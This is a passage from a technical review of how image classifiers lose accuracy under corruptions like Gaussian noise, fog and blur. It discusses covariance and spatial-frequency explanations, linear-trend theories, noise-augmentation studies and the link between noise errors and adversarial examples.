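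θᵀΣθ/‖θ‖² is the variance of clean images along the classifier's direction. When it is large, the noise adds little to it and accuracy barely changes, but when it is tiny, the noise variance is much larger. Both cases can have the same clean accuracy, because a direction with small variance can separate the categories just as well as one with large variance if the difference between the category means is proportionally small.

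For example, take two pixel values with μ = (1, 0.1), and let Σ be diagonal with variances 1 and 0.01. Classifier A uses only the first value, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Classifier B uses only the second, which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both have a clean probit of 1, which corresponds to 84.1% accuracy.

Adding isotropic noise of variance 0.25 raises the variance for A from 1 to 1.25 and lowers its accuracy to 81.4%. The same noise raises the variance for B from 0.01 to 0.26 and lowers its accuracy to 57.8%. The squared ratio above is 1.25 for A and 26 for B.

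Covariance-matched noise with the same total variance of 0.5 adds 0.495 to the variance of the first value and 0.005 to that of the second. This multiplies both variances by 1.495, and both classifiers then have 79.3% accuracy. The table also includes two classifiers that combine the values, one with the highest possible clean accuracy and one with the highest possible accuracy under the isotropic noise.

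| Classifier | Weights | Clean | Isotropic noise | Covariance-matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| B | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Best on clean data | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 87.6% |
| Best under isotropic noise | (0.8, 0.38) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

Under covariance-matched noise, the classifiers rank in the same order as on clean data. Under isotropic noise, the best clean classifier comes third of four. Its advantage on clean data comes from a large weight on the second value, and the noise affects that value most. Covariance-matched noise hurts classifier A more than isotropic noise does, so it isn't milder in general.

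The classifier that does best under the noise has weights proportional to (Σ + σ′²I)⁻¹μ. As the training set grows, ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector (an ℓ2 penalty), converges to the same weights if the penalty strength equals σ′². In this model, an ℓ2 penalty should therefore improve accuracy under isotropic noise without any training on noisy images.

Miller and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 500 dimensions. They gave 490 of them a variance of 1/2 and the other ten, chosen at random, a variance of 1/200. They trained logistic and ridge regression on 100 to 2,000 examples with many penalty strengths. The linear trend disappeared, and the classifiers with high noisy accuracy were those with strong ℓ2 penalties. Classifiers with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero, did not do well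 under noise. A likely reason is that a classifier with few nonzero weights can use only part of a signal spread over 490 dimensions.

The paper's appendix gives two different values for the noise variance in this simulation. One passage sets it to the average variance of a dimension, tr(Σ)/d, which is about 0.49, while the list of simulation settings gives 1/8. The conclusion is the same with either value. With unlimited training data and a typical draw of μ, the best clean classifier would have 99.3% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under noise would fall to about 72% with a variance of 1/8 and about 62% with 0.49. A classifier that ignored the ten low-variance dimensions would have only 92% clean accuracy, but under noise it would keep about 89% with a variance of 1/8 and about 84% with 0.49.

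### Covariance-matched noise on CIFAR-10

Photographs are far from isotropic. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so pictures vary a lot in overall brightness and coarse layout and very little in fine pixel-to-pixel differences. In the model, Σ has large variance in a few directions and tiny variance in many, so a classifier has many ways to resemble B. Noise with the same covariance would look like soft coloured blotches rather than speckle.

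Miller and colleagues added noise with the covariance of natural images to the CIFAR-10 test images, at a magnitude similar to the isotropic noise, and tested the same models on both. R² between clean and corrupted accuracy rose from 0.44 with isotropic noise to 0.93 with the new noise. Scatter relative to the trend therefore fell from 1.13 to 0.27, close to the value for the brightness corruption.

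This experiment is the strongest evidence for the covariance explanation, because it tested a specific prediction of the theory and changed only the kind of noise. It supports the explanation for networks too, although the derivation covers only linear classifiers. There is some reason to expect the derivation to carry over when the noise is weak, because a network's output then changes almost linearly with its input, and the squared length of the gradient replaces ‖θ‖². At severity 5 the noise is probably too strong for this approximation to be accurate.

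Miller and colleagues gave the two noises the same magnitude, which is a weakness of the experiment because noises of equal magnitude can lower accuracy by very different amounts. If the blotches lowered accuracy much less than the speckle, the trend would be tighter simply because the noise did less damage, just as very weak noise always gives a tight trend. In the two-value example, matched noise can be about as harmful as isotropic noise for some classifiers, but real networks may be better at ignoring blotches. A cleaner comparison would strengthen the matched noise until the average network lost as much accuracy as it does under isotropic noise, and then compare the scatter.

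The theorem also requires the covariance within a category, whereas the experiment used the covariance of all CIFAR-10 images, which includes the differences between category averages. The two are probably close for pixels, but the choice can matter in other settings. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies linear classifiers on the internal features of language models and relates their performance on new data to a similarity measure that depends on a covariance matrix. The relationship is close to linear with the total covariance (R² = 0.98) but less so with the pooled covariance (R² = 0.83). The mechanism there is different, since the wrong covariance bends the line into an S-shaped curve instead of scattering the points.

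Miller and colleagues present covariance as a possible explanation for some departures from the trend. Their explanation concerns all possible classifiers, so a pool of trained networks could still form a line under isotropic noise if they all relied on low-variance directions to the same degree. The wide scatter observed means that they do not, and later work on the spatial frequencies of corruptions examines this in more detail. Kim and colleagues measured the same means and covariances in networks' last-layer features, where the final classifier is linear.

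### Shot noise, impulse noise, blur and fog

The derivation covers additive Gaussian noise, but CIFAR-10-C has 18 other corruptions. A convincing explanation should also account for those, including corruptions that change the covariance but keep the trend.

Shot noise should break the trend as Gaussian noise does, because its average covariance is also close to a multiple of the identity. Its variance depends on brightness, but most pixel positions have medium brightness when averaged over many pictures. At half brightness, the severity 5 setting for CIFAR-10-C (c = 50) gives a standard deviation of 0.10, the same as Gaussian noise at severity 5. A linear classifier adds up thousands of independent noise values, and this sum is nearly normal even though the individual values are not. The main difference is that bright pictures get noisier sums than dark ones, which changes the formula for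 accuracy somewhat but not the role of low-variance directions. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' study, in which shot noise had one of the weakest trends on ImageNet-C.

Impulse noise leaves the values that it does not replace unchanged, so the difference between the category means shrinks by a factor 1 − c, where c is the fraction replaced, and the covariance becomes

Σ′ = (1 − c)²Σ + D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with roughly equal entries. For a mid-grey value the entry is about c/4, which at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13. The squared ratio of the clean probit to the noisy one is then 1 + θᵀDθ/((1 − c)²θᵀΣθ), which has the same form as before. For linear classifiers, then, impulse noise is just another kind of isotropic noise.

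The covariance of the noise may not be enough to predict a network's accuracy. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, removes most isolated black and white specks but is less effective against Gaussian noise. A network can learn something like a median filter, but a linear classifier cannot. Two networks could therefore rank one way under Gaussian noise and the other way under impulse noise of equal variance, and the covariance explanation could not predict which network would do better under each.

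Blur changes the covariance drastically because it removes fine detail and leaves coarse structure in place, but it shrinks the signal in each direction along with the variation. If a simple blur in the two-value example leaves the first value alone and multiplies the second by 0.1, the second value's mean and standard deviation both fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Classifiers A and B therefore still get 84.1%. The best clean classifier drops from 92.1% to 86.3% because its weights are now badly balanced, and the classifier that was best under noise drops from 85.2% to 84.2%.

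Varying the strength of an ℓ2 penalty would produce the classifiers between A and the best clean one. Across this range, clean and blurred accuracy both rise as the weight on the second value increases, while accuracy under isotropic noise falls over most of it. The model therefore allows a trend under blur, although a flat one in this example, but does not guarantee it. A classifier with weights (1, 100) would get 86.3% on clean data and 92.1% on blurred data, though training on clean pictures gives little reason to overweight the second value that much. The model is compatible with the mixed record of real blurs, of which only defocus blur is among the eight trends Miller and colleagues highlight.

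Fog is closer to the matched noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate it with the diamond-square algorithm, which makes smooth, cloud-like random patterns. Like photographs, these patterns vary mostly at a coarse scale, so fog should add variance mainly in directions where pictures already vary a lot. The comparison is rough, since fog also reduces contrast and its patterns may not have the covariance of CIFAR-10. One could compute the covariance that each of the 19 corruptions adds and check whether those that add more variance in the low-variance directions have looser trends.

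Miller and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain what separates CIFAR-10.2 and fog from Gaussian noise, and that it cannot predict which real shifts will show a trend. They suggest describing shifts by the process that generates them, but leave that to future work.

### Other conditions for a linear trend

Three other groups have derived conditions under which a trend should appear. They did not have image noise in mind, but their results can be applied to it.

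The argument in Mania and Sra (2020), *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, depends only on which pictures each model gets right, with no assumption about pixels or the form of the classifiers. It combines two conditions. The first, dominance, is that a less accurate model is seldom right where a more accurate one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. The second, closeness, is that when pictures are grouped by which of any three models get them right, the size of each group should not change much between the two test sets. The groups that all three get right or all three get wrong are excluded, because changes there change all three accuracies equally. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the groups shrank by at most 31% and grew by at most 38%, with an allowance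 of less than one percentage point.

Together, the two conditions keep the models close to a line. With perfect dominance and the closeness of ImageNet-V2, a model with 70% clean accuracy can be at most 5.5 points from the line through two models with 60% and 80%. If dominance can fail on 5% of images, the limit rises to 8.4 points. Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra construct one example with perfect dominance but no closeness, where the middle model is 20 points off the line. In another, closeness matches that of ImageNet-V2 but the models' errors are independent, and the middle model is 16 points off.

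Dominance depends only on the models and the clean test set, so for the same models, only closeness can explain a difference between fog and noise. Suppose one network gets 50% of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures right and another gets 10%, and both have at least 92% clean accuracy. The pictures that only the first gets right make up at most 8% of the clean test set and at least 40% of the noisy one. Under the limits measured for ImageNet-V2, a share of 8% could grow to only about 13%.

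Noise is therefore a very large shift by this measure, but the measurement requires labelled noisy pictures, largely restates the scatter, and doesn't identify the property of a network that makes it fail. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, because models on CIFAR-10.1 follow a very tight trend without meeting them. Mania and Sra found that some small groups grew so much on that dataset that the bound becomes nearly useless.

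*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies models that predict a number, using squared error instead of accuracy. The inputs are Gaussian, with different covariances in training and at test time. For ordinary linear regression, the test error is proportional to the average of r/λ over the principal directions of the training data, where λ is the variance along a direction in training and r is the variance along it at test time. With isotropic noise at test time, r = λ + σ′², so each direction contributes 1 + σ′²/λ. This equals Miller and colleagues' squared ratio for a classifier that uses only that direction. In the two-value example, the average of 1.25 and 26 is 13.6, and nearly all of it comes from the low-variance direction.

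Tripuraneni and colleagues nevertheless derive an exact linear relation between clean and shifted error. Their models are networks with one hidden layer of n random, untrained features, in which only the last layer learns, from m training examples. With no penalty on the weights and more features than examples, both errors have the form

a + b·m/(n − m),

with different constants a and b for the clean and the shifted data. As n changes, the two errors move together along a straight line. With fewer features than examples, the other terms also vary with n and the line breaks down.

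The derivation allows general changes of covariance, so isotropic noise does not in itself rule out a line relating clean and corrupted accuracy. It differs from Miller and colleagues' argument because it covers models that differ only in width, while theirs covers all linear classifiers at once. If something similar holds for real networks, each model family could have its own line under noise even when the whole pool is scattered, and the R² of 0.44 would partly result from mixing families.

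LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, reach a similar result for classification. They consider linear classifiers trained with an ℓ2 penalty in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. Across all choices of penalty strength, training set size, training loss and amount of label noise, a classifier's clean error e determines its shifted error e′. If the shift adds no directions that were absent from the training data, the relation is

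log tan(πe′) = log tan(πe) + constant.

The function log tan(πe) is nearly the same as the probit after rescaling, so this is close to the straight line that Miller and colleagues observed, with slope 1.

The result holds for a family of classifiers with the same features and the same type of penalty. With an ℓ1 penalty, the relation holds only for shifts in which the change of covariance is unrelated to the weights of the correct classifier. Different feature spaces also give different curves. LeJeune and colleagues trained several network designs to tell even from odd handwritten digits on MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, a more difficult collection. Each design followed its own curve during training, and the theory fitted every design's curve well except the ResNet-50's. The theory gives no single curve for a pool that mixes designs and training recipes, like the CIFAR-10 testbed.

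The main form of the theorem, though, assumes that the training data have equal variance in every direction where they vary. This excludes the low-variance directions on which the argument about noise depends. An ℓ2 penalty gives zero weight to directions where the training data don't vary, so noise there has no effect on the predictions. Noise does damage in directions where the data vary a little. A more general version in the appendix drops the equal-variance assumption.

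The theories of Tripuraneni and colleagues and of LeJeune and colleagues also define the correct answer for a shifted input in a way that does not suit image noise. They compute it from the shifted input by the same rule as in training, so a model with exactly the right weights makes no errors from the shift. A noisy photograph, however, keeps the label it had before the noise was added, and even a model with the right weights makes errors because the noise enters its weighted sum. The two theories therefore probably understate the harm from noise. Miller and colleagues' model keeps the original label, so it matches CIFAR-10-C better.

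LeJeune and colleagues treat noise explicitly in a different task, denoising, where a linear method reconstructs a signal from a noisy measurement. They vary the strength of the penalty and compare the error on the original signals with the error on signals from a shifted distribution. The relation between the two errors is close to a straight line when the noise is weak relative to the signal and clearly curved when it is strong. Even with strong noise, the points stay on one curve and don't show the scatter that classifiers show on CIFAR-10-C.

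## Training on noise, and the spatial frequencies of corruptions

In photographs, the low-variance directions that make some classifiers fragile under noise are mostly fine detail. The Fourier transform, the usual tool for separating fine detail from coarse structure, rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture, at most 16 for a CIFAR-10 picture 32 pixels wide. Low frequencies hold overall brightness and large shapes, and high frequencies hold sharp edges, texture and differences between neighbouring pixels.

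Photographs have most of their variance at low frequencies. A common approximation is that the variance is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave with 16 cycles has 1/256 of the variance of a wave with one cycle. Isotropic noise has the same variance at every frequency, because the Fourier transform amounts to a rotation of pixel space, and noise with equal variance in every direction still has it after a rotation. Noise that adds 1% to the variance at one cycle therefore adds 256% at 16 cycles, so it obscures fine detail but barely affects large shapes.

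The waves are also approximately the principal directions of the covariance of photographs, so the covariance argument applies with frequencies in place of directions. How much accuracy a network loses under noise should depend on how much it relies on high frequencies.

### Measuring which frequencies a network uses

Fine detail can be enough to classify a picture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, when the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies left, when they looked almost blank to a person. A network trained on ordinary pictures has both kinds of information available, but its training contains no information about which kind will survive a corruption.

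To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test pictures. Let U be a wave pattern with frequency (i, j), scaled to have length 1 as a vector of pixel values. The altered picture is

X′ = X + r·v·U,

where r is +1 or −1 at random and v sets the strength. They do this separately in each colour channel, measure the network's error rate on the altered pictures, and repeat for every frequency. Plotted as a grid with the lowest frequency in the centre, the error rates form a heat map of the network's weak spots. On CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and 1,000 test pictures. For comparison, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a typical length of 5.5, but it spreads over all frequencies.

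A network with ordinary training made many errors when pictures were altered at any but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues compared it with a network trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise and with one trained adversarially, meaning that each training picture was altered by the small change that most increases the network's error. Both were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. In a related test, which used random noise of fixed overall strength in a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

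Factors other than noise training also change these maps. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) take the Fourier transform of a network's gradient with respect to its input, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel value. They find that networks are sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Models in a typical pool differ in at least the last two. This supports the assumption behind the covariance explanation, that trained networks rely on low-variance directions to different degrees.

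### Gains on noise, losses on fog

Yin and colleagues tested six versions of the same network design on CIFAR-10-C. Two had a fixed filter in front of the network, either a low-pass filter that removes high frequencies or a high-pass filter that removes only the lowest ones. The last row is a network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that other researchers had tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark contains both. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five severities.

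| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 60.0% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| High-pass filter | 93.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% | 47.4% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
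| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 85.6% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

The noise-trained network and the high-pass network have almost the same clean accuracy, 93.7% and 93.8%. Under shot noise the noise-trained network is 39 points more accurate, a gap about as large as the one Kim and colleagues reported under Gaussian noise between networks in the same band of clean accuracy. Under fog the high-pass network is 16 points ahead. The two networks share an architecture and a training set, and differ mainly in which frequencies they use.

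Yin and colleagues computed what fraction of each corruption's change to a picture lies at high frequencies. The noise corruptions and many of the blurs change mostly high frequencies, which noise adds to and blur removes. Fog and contrast change mostly low ones. The higher this fraction was, the more noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter tended to help compared with ordinary training.

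The accuracy losses are worst at high severity. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report accuracy at each severity level in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. At the strongest contrast reduction on CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained network 55.3%, and the one trained on Gaussian noise 19.4%. At the strongest fog, the scores were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%, in the same order. A likely reason is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint variation, and all variation is faint in a very low-contrast picture.

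The tight fog trend that Miller and colleagues found depends on the pool of networks as well as on the corruption, because a pool with many noise-trained networks could not produce it. A line through the ordinary network in the table, with the slope of Baek and colleagues' fog fit, predicts 86% accuracy under fog at 93.7% clean accuracy. The noise-trained network scored 72%, 14 points lower.

Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is not always enough to make a network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which is low-frequency random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves in the heat map, as intended, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5.

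Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much of the picture, because photographs have little variance there, but that it cannot ignore low ones without losing most of it. Fog also reduces contrast, whereas independent noise does not, whatever its spectrum. Two corruptions with the same average spectrum can therefore be quite different tasks for a network.

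### More noise accuracy at the same clean accuracy

In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. A gentler method avoids almost all of this loss. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Training from scratch gave worse results.

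One version was trained on Gaussian noise with strengths drawn from the five ImageNet-C settings. Its clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 29% to 67% under Gaussian noise, from 27% to 65% under shot noise and from 24% to 64% under impulse noise. A second version, trained at a single strong setting (a standard deviation of 0.5), had 75.9% clean accuracy and 57% to 59% on the three noises, but did better than the first on the other corruptions. A third version was trained on speckle noise, in which bright values get more noise than dark ones. Speckle is not one of the fifteen test corruptions, but training on it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise to 55% and under impulse noise to 49%.

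On a scatter plot of accuracy under noise against clean accuracy, the first version is directly above the ordinary ResNet-50, 38 points higher. A line through AlexNet and the ordinary ResNet-50 on the probit scale has a slope of 1.2, and a network on that line would need a clean accuracy of roughly 94% to reach 67% under noise. Two networks are a poor basis for a trend, but the gap would be large with any plausible line.

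Mixing noise-trained networks with ordinary ones weakens the overall trend, even if each kind follows its own line perfectly. Suppose half the networks in a pool have ordinary training and half have noise training, and the two halves lie on parallel lines with a slope of 1.2, separated by 0.98 on the probit scale, as the two ResNet-50s are. Suppose also that clean accuracy in both halves is centered on 76% with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the probit scale, so that most networks fall between 69% and 82%. A single line fitted to the whole pool runs midway between the two lines, with a residual standard deviation of 0.49. Its R² is about 0.19, although each half alone would have an R² of 1.

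This does not mean that noise training causes the weak fit on CIFAR-10-C, where the networks differ mainly in design and ordinary training settings. But accuracies will also scatter around the fit if the networks vary in any property that has a similar but weaker effect than noise training.

### From one kind of noise to another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found that training on one kind of noise gave networks almost no robustness to another, so one may not be able to sort a pool into noise-trained and ordinary networks and fit a line to each. The study grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds, did better than people on that noise. It scored close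 to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, although the two noises look much alike to people.

Training on many distortions did not make networks robust to a noise they had not seen. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, but not on one of the two types of noise, scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

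Rusak and colleagues, who found strong transfer between noises, attribute the difference from Geirhos and colleagues' result mainly to the severity of the noise. The salt-and-pepper noise of Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of the pixels, whereas impulse noise in ImageNet-C replaces at most 27% of the colour values. Geirhos and colleagues also converted the pictures to grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so the signal was already much weaker. They trained their networks from scratch, while Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network that already worked and kept half of every batch clean. The two results are compatible if transfer works at moderate noise levels and fails when almost nothing of the picture is left.

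Ford and colleagues found a failure of transfer that is harder to explain by severity. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of random strength up to a standard deviation of 0.4 and tested it at severity 5. It scored 57% on noisy images generated in memory but 10% on the published, compressed ImageNet-C files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images. Averaged over all severities, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40% to 68% in memory but only from 37% to 40% on the compressed files.

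JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and leaves faint correlations between neighbouring pixels. A network that relies on noise being perfectly independent can apparently fail when the noise is slightly correlated. However, Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned network got its 67% on the compressed files, so the training method matters as well as the noise. The same network's accuracy on corrupted images can therefore vary widely depending on how the researcher stored the test images.

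The accuracy lost under fog through noise training also depends on whether the images are compressed. At the strongest fog, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 51% on images in memory and their noise-trained network scored 40%. On the compressed files, the scores were 43% and 40%. This probably explains part of why Rusak and colleagues, who used only the compressed files, saw accuracy under fog fall by just one or two points.

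Geirhos and colleagues also found that, under strong uniform noise, a standard ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. Under other distortions, it favoured other answers. This fits the idea that noise widens the spread between networks by pushing most pictures towards one wrong category. The observation is limited to strong noise and 16 categories, so it doesn't show how much of the spread on CIFAR-10-C comes from this effect.

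### Noise errors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change chosen to make a network misclassify it. Ford and colleagues argue that such images are closely connected to random corruption, although researchers had treated them as a separate mystery. For a linear classifier, the connection is exact.

Take a correctly classified picture at distance d from the classifier's decision boundary, which is a flat surface. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the picture in a random direction, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters, and it has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The picture crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

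d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest misclassified picture is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1·√3072 = 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than the random copies, 99% of which are still classified correctly. In so many dimensions, random noise almost never points straight at the boundary, whereas an attacker can choose the direction.

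The formula also fits the two-value example from the covariance argument. Classifier A's boundary is at distance 1 from the centre of each category, and classifier B's is at distance 0.1. B is therefore easier to attack as well as more affected by noise, although both classifiers have the same clean accuracy.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest adversarial example. For most pictures, the distance to that example was close to the linear prediction, but the agreement is loose for individual pictures. For one ImageNet picture, the formula predicted an error of a particular kind at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any kind of error found one at 0.024.

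For noisy pictures, a stronger result holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary is the best case for the classifier. A network can therefore be hard to attack around noisy pictures only if it makes almost no errors on them.

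Training on noise should therefore help against attacks, and training on attacks should help against noise. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 59% to 83%. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had since broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. An exception to this pattern was a network for handwritten digits that had learned to round pixel values to black or white. It resisted small attacks, but its accuracy in noise dropped from 97% to 78%.

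On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 20.5% under Gaussian noise, against 29.3% for the ordinary version. Its clean accuracy had also fallen, to about 60%. The rough line through AlexNet and the ordinary ResNet-50 predicts 14% under noise at that clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained network has positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Under fog it did badly by both measures, scoring 5.8% against AlexNet's 18.1%. Absolute accuracy matters most when choosing a network, and adversarial training lowered it. On the scatter plot, adversarial training moves points to the left, above the trend for noise and below it for fog.

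### Whether noise training only fits the benchmark

Training on Gaussian noise and then testing on it shows little about robustness in general, because anyone who knows the test corruption can add it to the training set. Shot and impulse noise are similar enough to Gaussian noise that gains on them may also show little about general robustness.

Training on noise also improves accuracy on some corruptions absent from training. Rusak and colleagues report that a single strong noise setting raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, excluding the noise corruptions, from 42.3% to 47.1%. The largest gains were on glass blur (27% to 38%), pixelation (45% to 55%) and JPEG compression (53% to 62%). Accuracy under fog, contrast and brightness stayed level or fell slightly. The usual reply, that noise training helps with unseen corruptions, is therefore right for those that damage fine detail, as the frequency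 argument predicts, but these results do not support a general gain.

Rusak and colleagues trained a classifier against noise from a small network, which learned at the same time to make that noise as damaging as possible. With noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, the classifier reached 76.0% accuracy on clean images and 47.7% on corruptions other than noise.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues held out each corruption in turn, trained on all the others, and tested on the one held out. Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way, and under shot noise it rose from 68% to 93%. That large gain is unsurprising because the training set included speckle and impulse noise, which are similar to shot noise. Accuracy under fog, which no other corruption in the benchmark closely resembles, rose by less than one point.

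The idea of a "close relative" needs a measure, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, constructed one. They take a network with ordinary training and record how much an image transformation shifts its last-layer features, averaged over a set of pictures. This gives each transformation a position in feature space. The distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption is then

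d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c)‖,

where f is the position of a transformation and the mean runs over samples c of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the closest sample instead of the average augmentation because networks remember rare examples well. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

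In one study, CIFAR-10 networks were trained with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations, none of which was a benchmark corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error on the corruption and the distance from its training transformations to that corruption was above 0.6. Distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, including fog and brightness. One of the nine transformations, solarize, puts bright pixels into a picture, and combinations that included it were closer to impulse noise and led to fewer errors on it. A training recipe can thus raise accuracy on noise without including noise, so "no noise in training" is a weak criterion for sorting a pool of models.

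Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error as on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many points each training method cuts from the average error on each benchmark, compared with ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the picture, AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of it, and DeepAugment distorts it by altering the internal values of another image network.

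| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise (3 by 3) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage. The new corruptions are not simply harder, because five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, including larger designs and one trained on extra data, showed no consistent decline.

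Even the remaining gain from the learned noise comes mostly from noise. The new benchmark includes one noise-like corruption, blue sample noise, on which this method cut the error from 68.6% to 35.8%. Averaged over the benchmark's ten corruptions, that accounts for 3.3 of the 3.8 points in the table. For AugMix, a broader recipe, blue sample noise accounts for 2.5 of 5.3 points. The other nine corruptions therefore contribute 2.8 points for AugMix and 0.5 for the learned noise.

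The objection is therefore fairly strong against noise augmentation. The reply holds within a family of similar corruptions, which includes some whose names don't suggest noise, such as glass blur and pixelation. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping some dissimilar corruptions out of development, as one does with test images. They note that the extra corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, such as speckle noise, are too similar to the test corruptions for that purpose. None of this shows whether the gains extend to natural shifts.

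### Noise augmentation and simplicity bias since 2025

Scores on CIFAR-10-C have risen well above those of 2019. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report an average of 93.54%, where Yin and colleagues' best network had 86% over a slightly different set of corruptions. They add a million generated pictures to the training data and repaint many of the pictures in the style of paintings, which replaces their textures but keeps their shapes. With an average that high, accuracy under noise is unlikely to be very low. Even if accuracy on the other corruptions were 97%, accuracy on the noise corruptions would have to average about 80%.

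Siedel and colleagues also compare against noise augmentation, excluding every noise type in the test sets, and report results on the dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues. Both choices address the objection about fitting to the benchmark better than the work of 2019 and 2020 did. Earlier noise methods remain strong competitors. When Siedel and colleagues wrote, the leading method for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, was NoisyMix, which combines noise in the network's features with AugMix.

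All of these methods change the training data, whereas Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, change the network itself. They study simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions, in CLIP, a family of OpenAI networks trained on pictures and their captions. They split pictures into low, middle and high frequencies and gradually replace one band of a picture with the same band from a picture in another category. The more the network's score for the correct category changes during the replacement, the more sensitive the network is to that band. Their measure of simplicity bias is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity.

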